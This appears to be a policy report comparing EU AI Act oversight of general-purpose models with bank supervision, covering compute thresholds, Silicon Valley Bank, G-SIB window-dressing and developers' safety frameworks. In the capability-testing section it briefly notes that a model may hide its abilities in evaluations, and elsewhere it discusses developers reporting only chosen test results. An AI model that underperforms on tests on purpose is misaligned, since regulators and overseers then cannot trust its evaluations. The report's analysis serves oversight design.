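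The need to update rules quickly also doesn't justify keeping every part of the Code optional. The deadline for reporting a death doesn't need to change often, even if the number of attempts a model gets in a hacking test may. EU financial law already puts such details in technical standards, separate from the main legislation. The European supervisory authorities draft these standards, and the Commission adopts them as regulations that bind every firm concerned. DORA's reporting deadlines became law this way.

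The EU could do the same for a few of the Code's more stable rules, such as the deadlines for incident reports and Model Reports and the minimum terms for external evaluation. Test methods and safeguards could remain in the Code, where experts can revise them more easily. The Commission would need a new legal power for this, and developers would no doubt lobby over the details. But a provider that disliked the resulting rules would have to challenge them in court, as a bank must, instead of declining to sign the Code.

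## How thresholds for stricter oversight have been raised or outgrown

The US Congress set the threshold for stricter supervision of large banks at $50 billion of assets in 2010 and raised it to $250 billion in 2018. The AI Act's threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. Many more models now exceed it, and better training methods let developers build capable models without reaching it.

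### How Congress raised the bank threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act applied the stricter standards to bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Some requirements began at $10 billion in assets and others at $50 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks*. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the law is named after, later said the $50 billion threshold was too low.

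The Senate voted to raise it by 67 to 31 in March 2018, and the House followed by 258 to 159 in May, according to NYU's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018) sets out the new tiers:

| Assets | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above $250 billion, and all G-SIBs | All enhanced standards apply automatically |
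| $100 billion to $250 billion | Federal Reserve stress tests, and other standards if the Federal Reserve chooses |
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Exempt, except that the bank must have a risk committee |

Banks below $100 billion left the tier at once, while regulators had 18 months to decide what to do with the next group.

Supporters of the law said it gave needed relief to banks that posed little danger to the system. However, adjusting the $50 billion threshold for economic growth would have raised it by much less than the law did. The US economy grew by about 37% in nominal terms between 2010 and 2018, which would have put the threshold at just under $70 billion.

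In October 2019 the Federal Reserve used its discretion to sort large banks into four categories. Most banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion went into the lowest category. The Fed now stress-tested them every two years instead of every year, and they no longer had to publish stress tests of their own. Most were also exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

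### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its assets had only just passed $50 billion when Congress raised the threshold. They then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as investors put money into its clients and the clients deposited it at the bank. The bank put much of it into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

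On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed it. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers risked losing money if they left it in the bank.

In April 2023, Michael Barr led the Federal Reserve's review of its own part in the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (Federal Reserve, 2023). He blamed the bank's board and managers first, but also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had done too little about the problems they did find. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks.

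Barr also blamed the relaxed rules, which had spared the bank several requirements:

- It did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio. Under the earlier rules, it would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.
- It could ignore paper losses on bonds that it held for possible sale when it calculated its capital. Counting them would have reduced its CET1 capital by $1.9 billion.
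- It would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024, three years after it crossed the $100 billion line.

KQED reported that the review linked these changes to a cultural shift toward less assertive supervision. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, published on bankregblog, called the findings on that shift the most interesting in the review and also the most nebulous. A supervisor's reluctance to press a bank is much harder to measure than a missing liquidity requirement.

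### Would the older rules have saved the bank?

Barr's team conceded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", although they would probably have made the bank more resilient (Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023)). The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts the criticism of the bank's managers and supervisors, but blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises rather than the 2018 law.

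The figures partly support this objection. A bank that meets the liquidity ratio can still fail if customers try to withdraw most of its deposits in two days. The largest paper losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds the bank said it would hold to maturity, and the older capital rules also ignored those losses. A stress test would probably not have exposed the problem either, since interest rates fell in the Federal Reserve's main scenarios.

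The older rules probably would not have saved the bank in the week it failed, but they might have forced it to raise capital or change its investments a year earlier, when its customers were calmer. Under the relaxed regime, the bank crossed the $100 billion threshold, but the requirements this triggered took effect too slowly to matter. The three-year wait for a stress test is the hardest part of that regime to defend, because the bank had tripled in size in two years.

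### Bank rules since 2025

In November 2025 American regulators relaxed a leverage rule that limits how much the largest banks can borrow, regardless of how risky their assets are. The 2026 proposals on capital and G-SIB surcharges would ease requirements further. Congress does not appear to have changed the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds again, so most of this easing reduces the requirements for banks under stricter oversight rather than exempting more banks from it.

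The EU has been more cautious. It has postponed the Basel rules on trading risks, but otherwise it has mostly discussed simplification. In December 2025 the ECB recommended merging several capital buffers and letting more small banks use simpler rules, but it wanted to keep banks as resilient as before.

### How the EU arrived at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The member states and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Parliament wanted duties for all developers of these models. In October 2023 Spain, which then represented the member states in the talks, favoured a compromise with heavier duties only for the most capable models.

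France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation instead of binding rules. France had a promising developer in Mistral AI and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha, and both countries feared that binding rules would hold these companies back before they could catch up with American ones. The political deal of 8 December 2023 kept the stricter tier, with training compute as the main criterion for placing a model in it.

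A few weeks earlier, US President Biden had ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. No known model had reached that level. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ already covered GPT-4, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Google's new Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵.

Mistral soon trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That estimate is too rough to show whether the model exceeded the threshold, but its successor took about twice the threshold amount.

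### The revision that has not arrived

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which Parliament or the member states can block within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. The AI Act requires the Commission to change it when necessary to keep up with technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the AI Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment.

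In July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief member states in September. An internal Commission note of February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities but ranked work on the other criteria for systemic risk lower (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

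By early December 2026 it does not appear to have adopted one. The Omnibus does not appear to have changed the threshold or the entry procedure either. It gave more relief to makers of high-risk products. For example, it moved machinery to a part of the Act with fewer direct obligations, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

California and New York use a higher compute threshold than the EU and add a revenue threshold. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its fuller duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same two figures, and the act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws target risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing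 AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). California officials must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

### How many models are above the line?

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found only one model on the EU market in July 2024 whose developer had reported crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, plus a handful that probably had. Epoch AI lists 33 models above that threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so the current number is almost certainly higher. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI inferred some of them from test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 in its checks.

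OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of the 33 models, and nine other developers built the rest. Supervisors' workload therefore grows faster than the number of companies they oversee.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share developers would use for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

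The EU could regulate fewer models than these forecasts count, because developers will not offer all of them in Europe and some generate only images or video. The forecasts also leave out modified models that might count separately, which could raise the number.

The AI Office would still struggle with numbers like these. If three people took four weeks to read each Model Report, 165 reports would occupy about 45 people for a year, which is more people than the whole AI safety unit has. Models that share a report or leave the market would reduce the load, while six-monthly updates would add to it.

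### Capable models below the line

Better algorithms and data let developers get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed after t years to match a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP is:

C = 10²⁵ ÷ gᵗ

If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP falls to 10²⁵ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, after three years. Three years have passed since the political deal on the EU's threshold.

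Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which corresponds to halving every six months. The choice of estimate makes a large difference:

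| Time to halve the compute | Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²² FLOP |

At the fastest rate, training a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would now take less than 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. That is an extreme case, and gains measured on one kind of task may not carry over to others. But even at the slowest rate, the model would fall well below the systemic-risk threshold.

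DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese developer released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation puts its training compute at 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests.

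Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the compute thresholds in the EU Act and the former US order do not cover this computing. If two companies ran the same model on a hacking task, one for a few seconds and the other for several hours, the model's training compute would be the same.

The most advanced models will not necessarily escape the tier, because developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train better models with more compute, not to save money. The models that fall below the threshold are more likely to match the leading models of two or three years ago, which matters only if those older abilities are still dangerous.

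### Raising the line or tying it to the largest models

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that growth in the number of models is a reason to raise the threshold and that growing efficiency is a reason to lower it. They add that society may learn to defend itself against a given capability, which would also justify a higher threshold.

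One proposal is a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewed twice a year, to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list (xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) are estimated to exceed it, though several others have no estimate and might qualify. Both of the listed Mistral models would fall below it, which helps explain why France likes the idea.

The EU could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, and cover every model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, although their range is six to 35. The rule would suit the AI Office's limited staff and fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones.

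On Epoch AI's figures, Grok-3 would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Gemini Ultra, from 2023, would be just above it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more capable model from 2025, would be below it at 3.4 × 10²⁵. One company could also move its rivals out of the tier by training an enormous model, even if the rivals' models had not become any safer.

Indexing makes more sense for American G-SIB scores than for AI models. A bank's danger depends partly on its size relative to the economy, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a competitor builds a stronger one.

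### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold accounts for efficiency gains because it applies regardless of how much compute a developer used. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes measuring expected harm from misuse. Analysts would choose representative scenarios, estimate the harm without AI, and use a model's test scores to estimate how much harm the model would add under the planned release conditions.

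Suppose criminals would carry out 10 serious cyberattacks a year without a model and 12 with it, at an average cost of €50 million each. The model adds €100 million of expected harm a year. If the developer restricts access and this prevents one of the two extra attacks, the added harm falls to €50 million. A regulator could then use the same measure to compare different companies' models.

Test results depend on uncertain estimates, and a model may hide its abilities. Tests also come later than compute estimates, so they work better as a second step. The Commission could keep requiring developers to notify it at 10²⁵ FLOP and use common tests to decide which models need the closest attention. It could add benchmarks by delegated act, but lighter legal duties for the other models would probably need new legislation.

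### Choosing models one by one

Case-by-case designation can catch a dangerous model that a general rule would miss. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins, because of its advanced capabilities and unusual inputs and outputs, even though it was trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose, which could be difficult because the Commission's indicative test covers models that generate language, images or video.

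Designation also works only if regulators are willing to use it. In 2019, the Federal Reserve could have kept more of the old standards for banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank, but chose not to. Dodd-Frank also lets a council of regulators place insurers and other non-bank firms in the stricter tier, and the council chose four: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife won a court case against its designation in 2016, and the council released the other three by the end of 2018. It has not designated another non-bank firm since.

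The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the compute threshold. Designating a capable model well below the threshold soon would show developers that using less compute does not guarantee an exemption. It would also test the Commission's power to do so in court while the number of such models is still manageable.

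## Whether stricter oversight changes what firms do

Economists have fairly strong evidence that close supervision makes banks more cautious, and some evidence that banks also learn to look safer on reporting dates. There is much less evidence on AI developers, partly because the Commission could not enforce their duties until August 2026.

### Banks that get more attention

Supervisors spend the most time on large and troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make close supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using differences between the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Supervisors in each district pay particular attention to its largest banks, and a bank that ranks near the top in one district might rank much lower in another. A top-five bank gets 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than a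 bank of similar size outside its district's top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog.

Three economists at the New York Fed matched top-ranked banks, which were more closely supervised, with banks in other districts that had a similar size, complexity and range of lending. The share of bad loans was about 15% to 25% lower at the top-ranked banks. If 2% of a matched bank's loans had gone bad, the figure at the top-ranked bank would be 1.5% to 1.7%. The top-ranked banks also had steadier earnings, especially in downturns. They were no less profitable than the others and did not grow significantly more slowly.

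Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours are associated with 9% to 10% less volatile earnings. This reduction in volatility makes a bank safer by about as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital. The two lowest capital surcharges for global systemically important banks are 1% and 1.5%, so the extra hours may improve safety as much as a surcharge does, although the two figures may not measure capital in the same way.

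The study cannot show which part of supervision works, because the hours cover everything from inspections to routine meetings. The leading banks in a district might also differ from their matches in unmeasured ways, such as facing weaker competition. Because large banks seldom fail, the economists had to measure risk instead of failures.

### When the supervisors left

In 1983, an office move nearly ended the supervision of savings and loan associations, which were mainly mortgage lenders, in Texas and four other states. The regional body that supervised them, called the Federal Home Loan Bank, moved in a hurry from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division quit. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had to cover almost 500 lenders as the industry headed for a crisis. In the later years of that crisis, supervisors normally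 covered at most three lenders each.

The supervisory office moved to Dallas for its better flight connections, not because of the lenders' condition, and the rules stayed the same. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, could therefore compare these lenders with similar ones elsewhere and treat the difference as the effect of losing supervisors.

The affected lenders raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their reported capital. More of them later failed, and the failures cost taxpayers more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent lenders. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern, so the local economy is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier draft, Kandrac and Schlusche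 (2017) estimated the increase at up to 5 points and found that the extra risk-taking stopped once supervisors and examiners from other regions arrived two years later.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than the district study, but it comes from an extreme case. Congress had just allowed these lenders into riskier business, many had very little capital, and supervision almost disappeared. The AI Office has a far less severe shortage of staff to oversee the largest developers, and the result does not show how much ten more people would achieve.

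### Looking smaller on 31 December

The G-SIB score uses year-end figures, so a bank can lower its surcharge by shrinking for a few days at the end of the year. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks close to a boundary between surcharge buckets, which had the most to gain from shrinking, with banks further away, before and after the surcharges took effect in 2016.

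The two groups had behaved much alike until then, but afterwards the banks near a boundary cut their privately negotiated derivatives significantly more at year-end. Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of the year-end fall in these contracts to the G-SIB rules, which is about half of the whole fall and roughly 5% of the world total. The €30 trillion is notional value, the amount used to calculate payments, and is far larger than what the banks could lose.

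Suppose the hypothetical bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets scores 235, which puts it in the second bucket. It needs to lose six points to reach the lowest bucket. The notional value of derivatives has a weight of one-fifteenth in the score, so the bank must reduce that indicator by 6 × 15 = 90 points, or 0.9% of the total for all banks in the sample. If that total is about €600 trillion, as the study's figures suggest, the cut is €5.4 trillion. The bank's surcharge then falls from 1.5% to 1.0%, and it needs €3 billion less capital.

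An earlier study that Naylor and colleagues review found that year-end reductions may have lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three of those banks avoided the G-SIB list. The evidence for short-term loans backed by securities is weaker, and Naylor and colleagues claim little about them.

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, questions the evidence in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*. The reforms that regulators prefer would require the Forum's members to calculate some indicators every day. Its scepticism was more reasonable when researchers could show only that balance sheets shrank in December, which might have had seasonal causes. The results of the comparison around the bucket boundaries are harder to attribute to the season. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end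 figures, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*.

AI developers have a similar incentive to stay just below 10²⁵ FLOP, for example by moving compute into activities they do not have to count.

### Did the post-crisis reforms work?

The broadest review, by the Financial Stability Board (2021), concluded that the reforms for systemically important banks had made them more resilient and easier to resolve, with a net benefit to society. The consultation version, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), reported that capital ratios had risen more at systemically important banks than at others. It also reported that global systemically important banks had not reduced the share of their assets that they lent, relative to the rest of the banking system, and that credit rating agencies in several countries had stopped assuming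 that the state would rescue a failing bank.

Other results were less encouraging. The average G-SIB still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions. Systemically important banks could still borrow more cheaply than their risks justified. According to Finadium's account of the final report, this advantage shrank after 2012 but stayed above its pre-crisis level. Nobody can measure it precisely. CORE Econ's *Too big to fail* describes 106 estimates from 19 studies, which range from around zero to 3.5 percentage points. At the top of that range, a bank with €100 billion of bonds would save €3.5 billion a year.

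The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that it cannot always attribute these changes to the reforms, since interest rates were unusually low and other new rules arrived at the same time. It was also judging reforms that it had helped to design. The economist Martin Hellwig thought its view of bank capital too narrow. For example, he points out in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (Hellwig, 2021) that a bank with plenty of capital can sell fewer assets after a loss, which also protects other banks. He說 in his subtitle that "too big to fail" is still with us, which became hard to dispute two years later, when the Swiss government rescued Credit Suisse.

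### What AI developers have put in writing

Most studies of AI developers look at documents, because outsiders can read those. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) grades the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

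Ten of the 12 companies did reasonably well on having a defined procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model. But all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Eight scored zero for having a senior risk officer, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often left the company free to decide later.

A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the best practice and the median was largest in risk governance, where banks have used risk officers, board committees and auditors for decades. Developers could copy much of this without waiting for scientific progress.

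These scores measure what companies promise in public, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and a careless one could score well if its document were well written. SaferAI also campaigns for strict enforcement, and one of its researchers, Siméon Campos, led the work the criteria are based on. However, the researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so companies can dispute specific scores.

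The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* covers more than documents. Its reviewers gave none of the nine companies an overall grade above C+ and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B− to F. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation.

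Meta has not signed the Code of Practice, but it came fourth in this index, ahead of Mistral, which has signed all of it, and xAI, which has signed the safety chapter. Signing the Code is therefore a poor guide to a company's grade, although the index also counts things that the Code does not cover.

A wider survey, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), examined the pages where developers describe their work on Hugging Face. Of 1,394 pages that mentioned the Act, 1,128 mostly contained short statements about who was responsible for complying, with little about how developers complied. Some developers may comply without mentioning the Act.

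### Was EU law the reason?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines approached in the EU and the United States, according to the Future of Life Institute. The timing suggests that the law had some influence, but does not show which law. California can fine large developers for violating the frameworks they must publish there, as Stelling and colleagues note, whereas the Code mainly requires signatories to send theirs to the AI Office. California's law therefore seems at least as likely as the Code to explain the longer public documents. Meta's update fits this explanation well, since the Code does not bind Meta.

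Developers were loosening other promises in the same period. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. All but Meta had signed the Code, which bars them from going ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. That duty may partly replace the old pledges, but the companies decide which risks are acceptable. EU law did not prevent this retreat, at least before the Commission could enforce the law.

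The incidents of 2026 make it even harder to isolate the effect of EU law. Even without the Act, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had good reasons to change their practices afterwards, including worried customers and the risk of lawsuits. No developer appears to have said that the EU's systemic-risk duties made it delay or cancel a release.

The clearest effect of EU law so far is that the AI Office receives information it would otherwise not have. The European Commission says it has used this information in its talks with providers, but outsiders cannot see whether providers do anything differently as a result.

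A better test would use Naylor and colleagues' approach to compare how many models just above and just below 10²⁵ FLOP had external testing, before and after enforcement began. There may be too few models near the threshold for a firm answer. But if the AI Office published the date and type of each external evaluation, even a small comparison would be more informative than grading documents again.

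### What the tier costs

No developer appears to have published what the systemic-risk duties cost it, which is a weakness in the complaint that they are too heavy. An invented example gives a sense of the scale:

- **Staff:** 60 people at €300,000 each = €18 million a year.
- **External testing:** four models at €2 million each = €8 million.
- **Total:** €26 million a year.

This is 0.5% of turnover for a developer with €5 billion, and 13% for one with €200 million. The duties could therefore be a minor expense for the market leaders and a serious one for a small European developer that has just crossed the threshold. A small developer could probably manage with fewer people, but it would still have to run the tests and protect the model's weights.

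The law adds only the cost of work that a company would not have done anyway. If the large developer would have done half the work without the law, the systemic-risk tier costs it €13 million. Companies that say they already follow good safety practices cannot easily call the full amount a regulatory burden.

The cost to banks seems to depend on which tool regulators use. Hirtle and colleagues found that closer supervision did not reduce profitability. The Financial Stability Board found that systemically important banks had become less profitable relative to other banks, but it expected this, because they held more capital and probably received a smaller hidden subsidy. Part of what these banks lose is a gain for taxpayers. Similarly, part of what an AI developer pays for required testing may be a gain for the people the testing protects.

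### Too heavy or too easy?

The best-known argument that the tier is too heavy comes from Meta's Joel Kaplan, who says the Code goes far beyond the Act. The French and German governments have wanted a higher threshold to spare their own developers. Their case is better than Meta's, because a new company, unlike Meta, may not be able to afford the staff to comply.

But some business groups want more enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained in July that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Soares. Many small companies build on large developers' models and have little to gain from lax oversight of those developers.

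Civil society groups mostly worry that the duties are too easy to satisfy on paper. According to Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the groups behind the open letter of November 2026, want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about their compute use and test results. Researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

Developers may argue that the median score of 18% reflects outsiders' expectation that AI companies adopt practices from nuclear power that nobody has yet worked out for AI, while campaigners can cite it as evidence that companies have promised very little. The campaigners have the stronger argument on governance, because the missing auditors and risk officers are standard at large banks.

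The Commission defends dialogue as its first tool, and American evidence gives that approach some support. Bank supervisors spend much of their time on meetings and confidential requests, and Hirtle and colleagues found that more supervisory time was associated with less risk at banks. In the United States, however, a supervisor's written notice usually describes the problem and sets a timetable. The bank draws up a plan for the supervisor to approve, and the supervisor checks its progress. A bank that does nothing can face a public order, a fine or limits on its growth. Talks with AI developers may work equally well, but outsiders cannot tell unless the AI Office discloses what it asked for and what it got.

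### When reports need a reader with power

A middle view is that documents are useful if someone can check them and act on the results. Stelling and colleagues come close to this view, saying that current frameworks may be better at helping a company improve itself than at helping outsiders hold it to account, because so much of the wording is too vague to verify.

The savings and loan case offers a rough test of this view. Examiners checked a lender's books for compliance with the rules, but they could not question the value of a loan or ask for a correction. Supervisors read the examiners' reports, judged the quality of the loans and the managers, and could press the board to fix a problem. Most of the officials lost in the move to Dallas were supervisors. Lenders kept reporting their capital ratios afterward, but many did so less truthfully.

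Examinations also fell sharply after the move and did not recover until 1986, so the effects of the two losses cannot be separated. Still, the case shows that written rules and financial reports did little to restrain these lenders once hardly anyone was following up on them.

The figures a bank reports for its G-SIB score can be accurate for 31 December and still mislead about the rest of the year. Asking for an average would help, but having more inspectors check the year-end figure would not help much. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to ask for every run of an important test, including failed attempts and earlier versions, instead of the result the developer chose to report.

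Documentation can also change who has influence inside a company. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may give a bank's risk managers more influence over colleagues who want to lend more. A safety team that has to justify a release in a Model Report might gain similar influence over a product team that wants to release quickly. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it at an AI developer.

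The AI Office could check how reliable developers' reports are by rerunning a random sample of the tests. Suppose a developer reports 200 results and 10% of them are seriously wrong. If the office picks 20 at random, and rerunning a wrong result always reveals the error, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The developer would not know in advance which results the office would choose, so it would have to take care with all of them. The office might need the developer's agreement, because Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model only for certain purposes, but a developer that is confident in its results would have little reason to refuse.
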